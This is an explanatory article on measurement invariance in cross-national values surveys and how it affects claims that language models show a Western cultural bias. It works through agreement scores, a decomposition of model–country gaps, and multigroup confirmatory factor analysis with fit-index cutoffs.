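# Telling model cultural bias apart from survey questions that measure differently across countries

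## Why a gap between a model and a country's survey answers has two possible explanations

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer multiple-choice survey questions written for people. Since the early 2020s, researchers have used this to study whose values a model's answers resemble. They give a model the questions from an international survey, compare its answers with those of respondents in each country, and compute an agreement score, which is any numerical measure of how close the two are. The scores are usually higher for rich Western countries than for the rest of the world, and most authors take the difference as evidence of cultural bias in the model. This interpretation assumes that the survey questions measure the same thing, on the same scale, in every country. Survey researchers call this property measurement invariance, and it often fails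 to hold in the surveys that model studies use.

One survey question asks whether homosexuality can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, answers 10. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) introduced the question in thirty different ways and got a 10 every time. In Sweden, 81% of the people interviewed in 2017 and 2018 chose 8, 9 or 10, according to King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023), so the Swedish mean must be between 6.7 and 9.4. The catalogue entry in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) gives the full count of answers for Jordan in 2018: 1,077 of 1,203 respondents chose 1, and only seven chose 8 or more. The unweighted mean of the valid answers is about 1.3.

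The simplest explanation is that GPT-4o expresses an acceptance of homosexuality that most Swedes share and almost no Jordanians do. If so, the gap reflects model cultural bias, meaning that the model would still be closer to Swedes than to Jordanians if the survey had no measurement faults. But the number a respondent picks also depends on how the question reads in translation, who is listening, and how people in that country tend to use a ten-point scale. A Jordanian and a Swede with the same attitude might therefore choose different numbers. Some of the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan would then come from how the survey measures attitudes, and retraining the model would be the wrong remedy for that part.

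Both explanations can be true at once, in any proportion. On this question, measurement differences can hardly explain the whole gap, since they would have to shift nearly a whole population's answers by several points. But most published scores are averages over ten or even hundreds of questions. On many of those questions, the countries' answers are much closer together, so a distortion of half a point can change which country appears closest to the model.

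### The surveys behind the comparisons

The World Values Survey has run since 1981 and covers 120 countries over seven waves, the latest from 2017 to 2022. National teams draw samples meant to represent all adults living in private households. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports that interviewers mostly visit people at home, though some countries also survey people by post, online or by telephone.

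Its European counterpart, the European Values Study, began at about the same time and has completed five waves, one every nine years. The two programmes share many questions. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) explains that researchers merge these into a joint file, the Integrated Values Surveys, covering 1981 to 2022. The comparison of Sweden with Jordan depends on such a merger, because the Swedish answers come from the European study and the Jordanian ones from the world survey.

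The European Social Survey has run every two years since 2002 in roughly twenty to thirty countries, with strict common rules for sampling and translation. Its questionnaire includes 21 short portraits of people, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, and respondents say how much each person is like them. The survey covers almost no countries outside Europe, so it cannot on its own show a gap between the West and other regions. It matters here mainly because methodologists have used it heavily to develop and try out tests of invariance.

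Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys are opinion polls on current issues in politics, media, technology, religion and ethnicity. Pew did not design most of the questions to be combined into measures of an underlying value. It also interviews people differently depending on the country. For Pew Research Center's *The Global Divide on Homosexuality Persists* (2020), interviewers telephoned respondents in Sweden, Germany and the United Kingdom but met those in Poland, Greece and Russia face to face. Pew withdrew China's data from an earlier report on the same subject, Pew Research Center (2013), because the Chinese questionnaire had made the results incomparable with those of the other 39 countries.

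The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede developed his Values Survey Module from surveys of IBM employees from around 1970. The 2013 edition has 24 questions on values, which researchers use to compute country scores on six dimensions, such as individualism. It is not based on representative national samples. Users are supposed to compare matched groups, such as employees doing similar jobs in different countries, and the manual warns against scoring individuals. A study that compares a model with Hofstede's published country scores is therefore largely comparing it with IBM employees surveyed about half a century ago.

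### The first findings of a Western tilt

Three studies from 2023 established the result that later work has mostly repeated. Their agreement is more informative because they used different questions and ways of computing closeness.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, worked at the AI company Anthropic and tested one of its models. They assembled 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, into a dataset named GlobalOpinionQA. For each question they recorded the probability that the model gave to every answer option and set it against the share of a country's respondents who had chosen that option. The agreement score of model *m* with country *c* over *n* questions was

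$$S_{mc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\bigl[1 - \mathrm{JSD}(P_{m,q},\,P_{c,q})\bigr]$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions of answers are identical and grows as they overlap less. The model scored highest with the United States, Canada, Australia and several European and South American countries.

The country with the highest agreement score did not always answer much like the model. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.7% of Turks and 83.1% of Russians chose it. The model was far from all three populations, and not much closer to Americans than to Turks. An agreement score ranks countries by their distance from the model, so it can show a Western tilt even when the model's answer matches no Western country's.

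Atari and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT the questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, drawing 1,000 answers to each to get a spread like that of a national sample. After cleaning, the survey data covered 262 variables and 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. They were farthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The team also correlated GPT's answers with the average human answers in each nation. This similarity declined with a nation's cultural distance from the United States (r = −.70 across the 49 nations with data).

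That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Muthukrishna and colleagues derived the cultural distances from earlier waves of the same World Values Survey, so national habits in answering questions could affect both variables. Atari and colleagues also found that GPT's similarity to a nation rises with the United Nations' Human Development Index (r = .85), and this result avoids the objection because the index contains no survey answers. But people with more schooling may also use rating scales differently, in which case development would correlate with how people answer questions as well as with their values.

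*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) has influenced later methods more than any other study. It placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which gives every country a position on two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values (World Values Survey, *WVS Cultural Map*, 2023). Both axes come from only ten survey measures. Eight cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion and national pride. The other two are an index of political priorities and an index of the qualities that parents should encourage in children.

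Tao and colleagues placed 107 countries and territories on the map using the Integrated Values Surveys of 2005 to 2022. They then told each model to respond as an average human being, asked it the ten questions in English, and measured the straight-line distance on the map between the model and every country. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, and GPT-3.5-turbo was 0.24 from Sweden and 5.14 from Jordan. All five models were towards the self-expression end, near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions, so two populations at the same point on the map can still answer quite differently.

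The map result held up in a 2026 replication with models from several parts of the world, but single questions can show the opposite pattern. In *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), Google's older PaLM model was closest to Russia and Vietnam, and farthest from the Netherlands, on whether one would object to homosexual neighbours. The Western tilt is therefore an average over many questions, and it depends on which questions are included.

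The three teams looked for causes in the model and their prompts, and pointed to mostly English training text, feedback from American raters, the outlook of developers, and prompting in English. Durmus and colleagues warned that surveys written for people have limited validity for a language model, and that the caveats of the social science behind the surveys also apply to their work. None of the teams tested whether the human answers were comparable across countries, and later authors have mostly followed them. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) uses the joint world and European data as its "ground truth" and mentions in half a sentence that some scholars see problems with comparability.

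### An equation for a survey answer

To say what "comparable" means, survey researchers separate an answer from the attitude behind it. They call the unobserved attitude or value the construct, and a single question with its answer scale an item. In the standard model an answer has four ingredients:

answer = intercept + loading × construct + error

With subscripts for person *i*, item *j* and country *c*, this becomes

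$$y_{ijc} = \tau_{jc} + \lambda_{jc}\,\eta_{ic} + \varepsilon_{ijc}$$

The construct score η is what the researcher wants to know. The loading λ is the number of points by which the expected answer moves when the construct moves by one unit. The intercept τ is the expected answer from a person whose construct score is zero. The error ε collects everything particular to this person and this moment, and averages out to zero over many people. (For items with only two or three options, researchers use a version with thresholds between the options in place of the intercept, but the logic is the same.)

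The subscript *c* on the intercept and the loading means that the relationship between an attitude and an answer can differ by country. Measurement invariance holds when that subscript is unnecessary, so that people with the same construct score have the same expected answer wherever they live. When invariance fails for a particular item, researchers call it differential item functioning. They distinguish three levels of invariance, each of which adds a condition to the one before and permits a further kind of comparison.

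**Configural invariance** requires the same items to belong to the same construct in every country, though the sizes of their loadings may differ. It can fail when a word in an item means different things in different places. Silvestre Cabrera, Royo Prieto and Aristegui Fradua (2024), in *Attitudes towards Homosexuality in Europe*, report that people in some rural areas of the Maghreb use "homosexual" for married men who have relations with other men but not for unmarried men, and that people in parts of rural Mexico use it only for men who take the receptive role. In those places, answers to an item on homosexuality might correlate with views on marital fidelity or manliness, whereas in Sweden they correlate with tolerance of minorities. A researcher would then have no common construct on which to compare the two places. If configural invariance does hold, researchers can say that people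 in both countries organise their attitudes along the same lines, but they cannot yet compare the countries' scores.

**Metric invariance** adds the requirement of equal loadings, meaning that a one-unit increase in the construct changes the answer by the same number of points in every country. The petition item on the cultural map could fail this requirement. Suppose that campaigners in one country collect signatures on every high street, while people in another can lose their jobs for signing. A somewhat stronger wish to have a say in politics will often turn "might do it" into "have done it" in the free country, but the same increase barely changes the answer in the repressive one, so the loading there is small. The correlation between petition signing and education would then look weaker in the repressive country even if education shaped political attitudes just as strongly there. When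 loadings are equal, researchers can compare across countries how constructs relate to one another and to age, income or schooling.

**Scalar invariance** requires equal intercepts as well as equal loadings. It fails when something shifts a whole country's answers up or down by a constant amount, regardless of people's attitudes. In an invented example, an item has a loading of 1.5 in two countries but an intercept of 6 in the first and 5 in the second. People with a construct score of 1 have an expected answer of 7.5 in the first country and 6.5 in the second, although their attitudes are identical. Such a shift could come from a harsher translation of "justifiable", or from the presence of an interviewer in a country where respondents fear that a tolerant answer will get them into trouble. A researcher may compare means and say that one population holds a value more strongly than another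 only when both loadings and intercepts are equal.

Agreement scores lean on this last and most demanding level. A country's mean on an item, under the equation, is

$$\bar{y}_{jc} = \tau_{jc} + \lambda_{jc}\,\bar{\eta}_{c}$$

where the bars stand for averages over the country's respondents. Studies of models observe the left-hand side and draw conclusions about the construct mean on the right. Jordan's 1.3 on the homosexuality item is a single number, but it depends on an intercept, a loading and a construct mean, and no amount of arithmetic can recover three unknowns from it. A second country, or a model, adds another number without removing the difficulty. Researchers make headway only with several items for the same construct, because they can then ask whether one item departs from what the others would lead them to expect. The Western tilt also appears in studies that compare whole distributions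 of answers, as Durmus and colleagues did. These need comparable intercepts too, since a shift of the whole distribution changes how far it overlaps with the model's.

### Faults in the sample are a separate matter

Survey data can misrepresent a country even when the questions work equally well everywhere, because the sample was unrepresentative or the answers are out of date. Sampling error is a minor concern in the opening case. The Jordanian sample has 1,203 people and the Swedish one 1,198, according to World Database of Happiness' *Study European/World Values Survey (2021)*, which is enough to estimate a percentage to within about three points if the sampling was sound. Old data is a more serious problem. The share of Britons who consider homosexuality justifiable rose from 12% in 1981 to 33% in 2009 and 66% in 2022, according to King's College London, while Tao and colleagues averaged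 each country's results over all the surveys it had taken part in since 2005. A model that exactly matched British opinion in 2022 would therefore differ from that average. Weighting can correct some unrepresentative samples, and new fieldwork can replace old data, but neither fixes unequal intercepts or loadings, and a larger sample only estimates the distorted mean more precisely. The interview method is part of fieldwork but can also affect measurement. In the European Values Study of 2017, according to GESIS's *EVS 2017 (ZA7500)*, one Dutch sample answered online in the autumn of 2017, while Ukrainians answered interviewers with paper questionnaires in November 2020. The three-year gap is a timing problem. But if people report more or less tolerance when an interviewer records their answers, the method has shifted the intercept, and scalar invariance fails however well each team drew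 its sample.

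## Splitting a regional gap into substance and measurement

Whether unequal measurement spoils a comparison depends on the purpose of the comparison. A polling company may want a model to forecast the answers that interviewers will record in Jordan. If measurement faults lower those answers by half a point, a good forecast is half a point lower too, and correcting the data first would mean scoring the model against the wrong numbers. But a claim that a model shares the values of Swedes more than those of Jordanians is about what people in the two countries think. For that claim, the half point is a confound because it does not reflect a difference in values.

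Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, makes much the same distinction between which national profiles a model resembles and whether its answers reproduce a population's. Wang gave two small open models the demographic profiles of European Social Survey respondents from 30 countries and put 42 questions to each simulated person. For the better model, the simulated country means had a median correlation of 0.44 with the real ones. They were still poor forecasts, since averaging the survey means of a country's neighbours came closer to its real mean on 41 of the 42 questions. Neighbouring countries may also share habits of answering surveys, which a forecast can legitimately use.

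Some studies use both standards, resemblance and forecasting. Durmus and colleagues first asked the model survey questions as written, which tests resemblance, and then asked how someone from a named country would respond, which tests forecasting. When asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when the prompt named Russia. About 31% of Russians had chosen that answer, so the second figure is a bad forecast whether or not their answers reflected their beliefs. Rystrøm and colleagues define cultural alignment as reproducing the distribution of a population's answers, which is a forecasting standard, but they also define US-centric bias as closer alignment with American answers than with local ones. Researchers can report such a difference as unequal forecasting accuracy without testing for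 measurement invariance, but they need the test to interpret it as a difference in values.

### The decomposition

A country's mean on an item equals its intercept plus its loading times its average construct score. To separate values from measurement, a researcher picks a reference intercept and loading, for example those of one country, and asks what mean every other country would have if its people used the item in the reference way. For country *c* and item *j* this equated mean is $\tau_{0j} + \lambda_{0j}\bar{\eta}_c$, where the subscript 0 marks the reference values. Adding it to the gap between the model's average answer *m* and the recorded country mean, and subtracting it again, gives

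$$m_j - \bar{y}_{jc} = \underbrace{\bigl[m_j - (\tau_{0j} + \lambda_{0j}\bar{\eta}_c)\bigr]}_{\text{substantive term}} - \underbrace{\bigl[(\tau_{jc} - \tau_{0j}) + (\lambda_{jc} - \lambda_{0j})\bar{\eta}_c\bigr]}_{\text{measurement term}}$$

The measurement term is the recorded mean minus the equated mean. It is zero for the reference country and negative for a country where something about the measurement lowers the answers.

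The substantive term is a difference in values only if we also assume that the model answers on the reference scale. The model's answer is then $\tau_{0j} + \lambda_{0j}\eta_m$, where $\eta_m$ is the construct score that the answer expresses, and the substantive term becomes $\lambda_{0j}(\eta_m - \bar{\eta}_c)$.

Survey methodologists already use this kind of algebra for change over time. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, describe a method that splits the change in an item's mean into parts due to changes in attitudes, intercepts and loadings. They consider its extension to groups such as countries unfinished, partly because countries, unlike time points, have no natural order to determine which one should be the reference.

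### A worked example

Take an invented item with answers from 1 to 5 and a loading of 0.8 in two countries. Country A is the reference.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Average construct score | 0 | −0.5 |
| Recorded mean | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Equated mean | 3.0 | 2.6 |

A model answers 3.8, which is 0.8 from A's mean and 1.7 from B's, so a study that compares means would report that the model is 0.9 points closer to A. With B's equated mean of 2.6, the second gap shrinks to 1.2. The model does express values closer to A's, but only 0.4 of the 0.9 points is substance, and the other 0.5 is measurement.

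The same shift can also hide a difference. A model that answers 2.0 is 1.0 below A's mean and only 0.1 below B's recorded mean, so it seems to match B almost perfectly, but it is 0.6 below B's equated mean. A lower intercept reduces a country's recorded answers, which moves them away from models that score higher and towards models that score lower. So unequal measurement can exaggerate a Western tilt on one item and conceal one on another.

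When a model's answer falls between the two countries' means, putting B's mean on A's scale can change which country the model is closer to. An answer of 2.7 is 0.3 from A's mean and 0.6 from B's recorded mean, but 0.1 from B's mean once it is on A's scale. The same reversal happens for any answer between 2.55 and 2.8.

That reversal depends heavily on the assumption about the model's scale. If the model used the item as people in B do, an answer of 2.7 would express a construct score of 0.25, which is closer to A's average. Human data can't settle which scale a model uses, and it may use none of them, since Wang's models ranked countries backwards on some items until the prompt described the ends of the scale in words. The result for an answer of 3.8 is more robust, because the model is above both countries on either scale and the difference in substance is 0.4 points each time.

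Inferring a construct score from one answer is risky even when intercepts and loadings are equal across groups. *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) shows that two people with the same test score can have different expected scores on the underlying trait if their groups have different averages. Part of any test score is error, so the best estimate for a person lies between their own score and their group's average. With a reliability of 0.7 in both groups and group averages half a unit apart, the two estimates differ by 0.15 units. A model belongs to no population, so nobody knows which average to use in its estimate. Asking it many items on the same construct reduces the problem.

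### Intercepts usually matter more than loadings

Suppose that B's loading is 0.6 instead of 0.8. Its recorded mean rises to 2.2 because the loading shift of −0.2, multiplied by the average construct score of −0.5, adds 0.1. The intercept shift still lowers the mean by 0.5. A loading shift has little effect on the mean of a country whose average construct score is near zero, but an intercept shift changes the mean by its full amount in every country. *Analyzing Observed Composite Differences Across Groups*, a simulation study, reports a similar pattern for scores that combine several items. Unequal intercepts distorted differences between groups substantially, and unequal loadings only slightly.

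*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models with respondents to the European Social Survey and cites earlier findings of metric invariance for that survey's value portraits. Metric invariance requires only that loadings be equal across countries, so those findings don't show that the intercept part of the measurement term is zero.

Unequal loadings also make the split depend on whether A's or B's loading is used as the reference. The half-unit difference in construct scores between A and B amounts to 0.4 points at A's loading of 0.8, but 0.3 points at B's loading of 0.6. Both figures are correct, and a careful study would report both.

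*Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026), a study of human respondents, sets the measurement term to zero by assuming common intercepts and loadings. It says this assumption is "not exactly true" and recommends reading its country levels on social liberalism only as an ordering. That is sensible, but even an ordering can be wrong. Suppose a third country uses A's scale and has an average construct score of −0.8. Its recorded mean would be 2.36, above B's 2.1, even though its people score lower on the construct.

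### How each agreement score responds to a shift

Published studies rarely use the plain distance between two means. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 studies, which together use about ten different scores. Unequal measurement does not affect all these scores in the same way.

The mean squared difference is closest to the example. Researchers rescale every item to run from 0 to 1 and average over *n* items:

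$$\mathrm{MSD}_{mc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(m_j - \bar{y}_{jc})^2$$

An intercept shift enters this score in full, and squaring gives it more weight the farther the model already is from the population. For the model that answers 3.8, the squared gap is 0.04 with A and 0.18 with B, but the gap with B would be 0.09 without the shift. Measurement accounts for 64% of the extra distance to B, up from 56% before squaring. In Libovický's figures for human populations, the United States and Britain differ by 0.009 in the World Values Survey, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. An intercept shift of half a point on every five-point item would make two populations with identical values differ by 0.016, more than the difference between Americans and Britons.

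Other scores compare whole distributions of answers. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's distribution *P* and the country's distribution *Q* is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\ln\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\ln\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

where *k* runs over the answer options. The Jensen-Shannon distance that Durmus and colleagues used is its square root. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) warns that distances and divergences are not directly comparable; a divergence of 0.09, for instance, is a distance of 0.3.

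This score treats the options as unordered labels, so a shift in people's answers affects it only if it moves them into or out of options that the model uses. GPT-4o answered 10 every time on homosexuality, so its score there depends only on the share of respondents who chose exactly 10. A gentler translation that moved most Jordanians from 1 to 5 would leave Jordan's agreement with GPT-4o unchanged, while one that moved some Swedes from 10 to 9 would reduce Sweden's.

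The Wasserstein distance respects the order of the options. It is the average number of scale points by which answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For an item with *K* options,

$$W(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\bigl|F_P(k) - F_Q(k)\bigr|$$

where *F*(*k*) is the share of answers at option *k* or below. Studies usually divide it by *K* − 1, the largest possible value. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) then subtracts the result from 1 and averages over questions, so that a perfect match scores 1. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) applies Wasserstein to ordered answers and keeps Jensen-Shannon for unordered ones, which seems the right division of labour.

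In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, for example, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked a Polish model, Bielik, to answer as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education and rate the importance of God from 1 to 10. Bielik answered 5 in 90% of its replies, while 37% of Americans in that group had chosen 10. The distance between the two sets of answers was 0.365 of the maximum, or about 3.3 scale points per answer. An intercept shift changes this distance by the full size of the shift when a country's respondents all rate higher than the model or all rate lower. If some rate higher and others lower, part of the effect cancels out, because some answers move towards the model's as others move away.

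Loadings matter more for distributions than for means. In the standard equation, a larger loading spreads a country's answers further apart even if attitudes there vary no more than elsewhere. A model that always gives the same answer will then look farther from that country, although no intercept has shifted and the average construct score may be zero. Some studies, including *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026), instead score each simulated person against a real respondent. Under that scoring, any model that favours the middle of the scale does worse on a population that favours the ends.

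Correlation across items is less sensitive to some shifts. It asks whether the model gives high answers where the country does:

$$r_{mc} = \frac{\sum_j (m_j - \bar{m})(\bar{y}_{jc} - \bar{y}_c)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (m_j - \bar{m})^2\,\sum_j (\bar{y}_{jc} - \bar{y}_c)^2}}$$

Here $\bar{m}$ and $\bar{y}_c$ are averages over all items. A shift that raises every item by the same amount cancels out, but a shift on a few items does not. The score therefore also ignores real differences in level. Wang's better model overshot the answers of every country, by 0.36 scale points on average in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria, but its correlations across items were still 0.91 and 0.69. Wang's main results instead correlate country means on one item at a time, which removes only a shift common to all countries and leaves each country's own shift in the data.

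Rystrøm and colleagues rank topics by the share of people in favour and correlate the rankings. Even a uniform shift in answers only partly cancels under this method, because it carries many people across the midpoint on a divisive topic and few on a topic where nearly everyone agrees. The countries in their study mostly correlate with one another at between 0.7 and 0.95, so shifts on a few topics may determine which country comes out closest to a model.

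The cultural map first turns each item into a standardised answer *z* and then adds the items up with two sets of weights, *a* and *b*, one for each axis:

$$d_{mc} = \sqrt{\Bigl(\sum_j a_j(z_{jm} - z_{jc})\Bigr)^2 + \Bigl(\sum_j b_j(z_{jm} - z_{jc})\Bigr)^2}$$

A shift on one item moves the country in the direction given by that item's two weights. Shifts on several items can add up or cancel out, and the country may end up nearer to the model or farther away. Larger differences on the map take more distortion to erase. In the results of Tao and colleagues, Jordan's position would have to be off by at least 3.9 units for its true position to be as close to GPT-4o as Finland is. The distances of Finland and Andorra from the model differ by only 0.01 units, so almost any error could reverse their order.

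### Comparing two models on one country

Many studies ask a narrower question, such as whether a new model is closer to a country than its predecessor. Both gaps then involve the same country mean, and it disappears from the signed difference:

$$(m_{1j} - \bar{y}_{jc}) - (m_{2j} - \bar{y}_{jc}) = m_{1j} - m_{2j}$$

Comparing two models against the same country removes the country's intercept. A researcher can therefore say that one model gives more tolerant answers than the other, regardless of any flaws in the survey, provided that both models use the scale in the same way.

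The intercept matters again when asking which model is closer to a country, because closeness depends on absolute distance. Suppose one model answers 2.0 and another 2.8 on the invented item. The first model is closer to B's recorded mean of 2.1, at a distance of 0.1 versus 0.7. The second is closer to the equated mean of 2.6, at a distance of 0.2 versus 0.6. The ranking flips because the midpoint between the models, 2.4, lies between B's two means. If the models had answered 3.3 and 3.8, only a shift of more than 1.45 points could have reversed their order. A researcher who can put an upper limit on the shift can therefore often show that it doesn't change a ranking of models, even without knowing its exact size.

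The same reasoning applies to the cultural map, where misplacing a country can reverse the order of two distances only if the error is at least half the difference between them. Tao and colleagues also told each model to answer as a person born and living in a given country. For Jordan, this instruction cut GPT-4o's distance from 4.10 to 0.36. Jordan would have to be misplaced by at least 1.87 units to cancel this improvement, which is more than the distance between GPT-4o's default position and Uruguay. The average distance over all countries fell less, from 2.42 to 1.57, and Finland's grew from 0.20 to 2.43. An average error of about 0.43 units would be enough to cancel the overall gain if the error in every country made the instruction look more effective than it was.

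## Testing whether a survey measures the same thing in every country

The calculations so far treated intercepts and loadings as known. In practice, researchers estimate them from people's answers, usually with multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. If two countries differ only in their average construct score, their means on that construct's items should differ in proportion to the loadings, so an item that departs from this pattern probably has unequal intercepts. Researchers therefore fit the equation for a survey answer to all countries at once, constrain more of its parameters to be equal across countries at each step, and check each time how well it still fits the data.

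### Choosing the items and fitting each country alone

A test begins with a construct and a set of items meant to measure it. Lomazzi (2018), in *Using Alignment Optimization to Test the Measurement Invariance of Gender Role Attitudes*, examined the gender questions in the sixth wave of the World Values Survey. In the 59 countries she used, 89,320 respondents rated six statements from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". An exploratory factor analysis, which identifies items whose answers rise and fall together, showed that a statement about making one's parents proud did not belong with the others. Lomazzi kept the remaining five: children suffer when their mother works for pay, men make better political leaders, men make better business executives, university matters more for a boy, and being a housewife is as fulfilling as paid work.

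The researcher then fits the model in each country separately, because comparing countries is of little use where the items do not measure a single construct. The model failed at this stage in Nigeria and Pakistan, which left 57 countries.

This screening is less objective than it looks, because the result can depend on whether researchers weight their samples. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, applied it to a 12-item scale of trust in scientists with data from 68 countries and regions. When they weighted the samples to match each population by sex, age and education, eight of the ten sub-Saharan African countries failed. Without weights, only two failed. A study of a Western tilt would lose some of the populations it most needs if it dropped those eight countries. Some methodologists skip the screening because they think it is unrealistic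 to expect good fit in every one of several dozen countries.

A construct has no natural unit, so the researcher must also fix its scale. One way is to set a marker item's loading to 1 and its intercept to 0 in every country, which expresses the construct in that item's units. The other is to set the construct's average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. Researchers do this in every country at first, but only in a reference country once the loadings and intercepts are equal, so that they can estimate how far the other countries' averages lie from it. Both ways produce the same overall fit, but a marker item can mislead researchers who are looking for faulty items. If a harsh translation lowers answers to the marker by half a point in one country, the model estimates a lower construct score there, and the sound items then look too high.

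### Three models and their fit

Each level of invariance has its own model. The configural model lets loadings and intercepts differ between countries. The metric model makes the loadings equal, and the scalar model also makes the intercepts equal, while average construct scores may still differ. Some researchers add a strict model, which also makes the error variances equal. Methodologists disagree about whether comparing means requires this step, according to *Differences in Gender Norms Between Countries* (Weziak-Bialowolska, 2014). Agreement scores based on whole distributions of answers do require it, because a noisier item spreads out a country's answers even if attitudes there are no more varied.

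The basic measure of misfit is chi-square (χ²), which grows with the distance between the means, variances and covariances in the data and those that the model implies. For a correct model it should be about equal to the degrees of freedom (*df*), the number of those means, variances and covariances minus the number of parameters estimated. Researchers convert it into more readable indices:

- The comparative fit index (CFI) is the share of a baseline model's misfit that the tested model removes, where the baseline assumes that the items are uncorrelated; 1 is perfect.
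- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the misfit per degree of freedom, adjusted for the number of respondents; 0 is perfect.
- The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is the typical difference between the correlations in the data and those that the model implies; 0 is perfect.

With *G* countries and *N* respondents in total, and the subscript 0 for the baseline model, the first two are

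$$\mathrm{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2 - df}{\chi^2_0 - df_0}, \qquad \mathrm{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{G\,(\chi^2 - df)}{df \cdot N}}$$

By convention, a model fits well if its CFI is above 0.95 and its RMSEA is below 0.05, and acceptably if its CFI is above 0.90 and its RMSEA is below 0.08. The upper limit for SRMR is 0.08.

The chi-square significance test rejects almost every model at the sample sizes of international surveys, because the same misfit produces a larger chi-square when there are more respondents. Yang and Ma's model has 48 degrees of freedom in each country, so any chi-square above about 65 is statistically significant. Switzerland, with 997 respondents, had a chi-square of 202, and Germany, with 8,014, had one of 1,267, even though the model fits the two countries about equally well (RMSEA of 0.065 in Switzerland and 0.069 in Germany). Having many countries makes this problem worse.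 Sokolov (2019), in *Sensitivity of Goodness of Fit Indices to Lack of Measurement Invariance*, reports that when Rutkowski and Svetina simulated surveys of 10 and 20 countries, the chi-square test indicated unequal loadings and intercepts even when they had made all of them equal.

### How much worse the fit may become

Each set of parameters held equal across countries makes the model fit somewhat worse, so researchers need a limit on how much worse it can get. Cheung and Rensvold proposed in 2002 that a step fails if CFI falls by more than 0.01. Chen kept this limit in 2007 and added supporting ones: RMSEA should rise by no more than 0.015, and SRMR by no more than 0.030 when the loadings are held equal and 0.010 when the intercepts are. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, which tests a questionnaire on children's teeth, applies the same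 figures and notes that there is no consensus on them.

These limits come from simulations with two groups. For 10 or 20 countries, Rutkowski and Svetina suggested in 2014 letting CFI fall by up to 0.02 and RMSEA rise by up to 0.03 at the loadings step. At the intercepts step, they allowed RMSEA to rise by only 0.01.

Sokolov extended the simulations to 50 countries, with 500 artificial data sets in each of 81 conditions. CFI generally separated data with equal parameters from data with very unequal ones, but it often missed small inequalities. RMSEA was less dependable. If two items had something in common besides the construct, RMSEA often improved when Sokolov forced the loadings to be equal, whereas a warning signal should get worse. Sokolov settled on a limit of 0.01 for the fall in CFI at both steps, but found no limit that worked in all conditions. Sokolov advises researchers to simulate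 data that resemble their own survey and see how the indices behave there.

Results close to a limit can also depend on how the researcher defines the construct. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) tested a scale of public support for military AI in nine countries. With a single construct, CFI fell by 0.015 at the intercepts step, so the scale failed. With separate constructs for lethal and non-lethal uses, CFI fell by 0.009 and the scale just passed.

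### A published test from start to verdict

Lomazzi's results for the five gender items in 57 countries were as follows.

| Model | χ² | *df* | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 2,902 | 285 | 0.964 | 0.078 | 0.032 |
| Metric | 7,763 | 509 | 0.900 | 0.097 | 0.090 |
| Metric, except two loadings | 4,008 | 397 | 0.950 | 0.078 | 0.050 |
| Scalar, except two loadings and three intercepts | 6,283 | 453 | 0.919 | 0.093 | 0.063 |

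The configural model fits acceptably, though its RMSEA is only just below 0.08. Making all the loadings equal lowers CFI by 0.064, which means the share of the baseline misfit that remains unexplained rises from 3.6% to 10%. This drop in CFI is more than three times even the looser limit used for many countries. The five statements are therefore not equally good indicators of gender attitudes in all 57 countries.

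To find which items measure differently across countries, researchers look at modification indices, which estimate how much chi-square would drop if a parameter were allowed to vary. Lomazzi used them to choose which loadings to free, those of the housewife and university items. CFI then rose to 0.950, 0.014 below the configural model. That gap exceeds Cheung and Rensvold's limit but is within Rutkowski and Svetina's, and Lomazzi accepted it as borderline.

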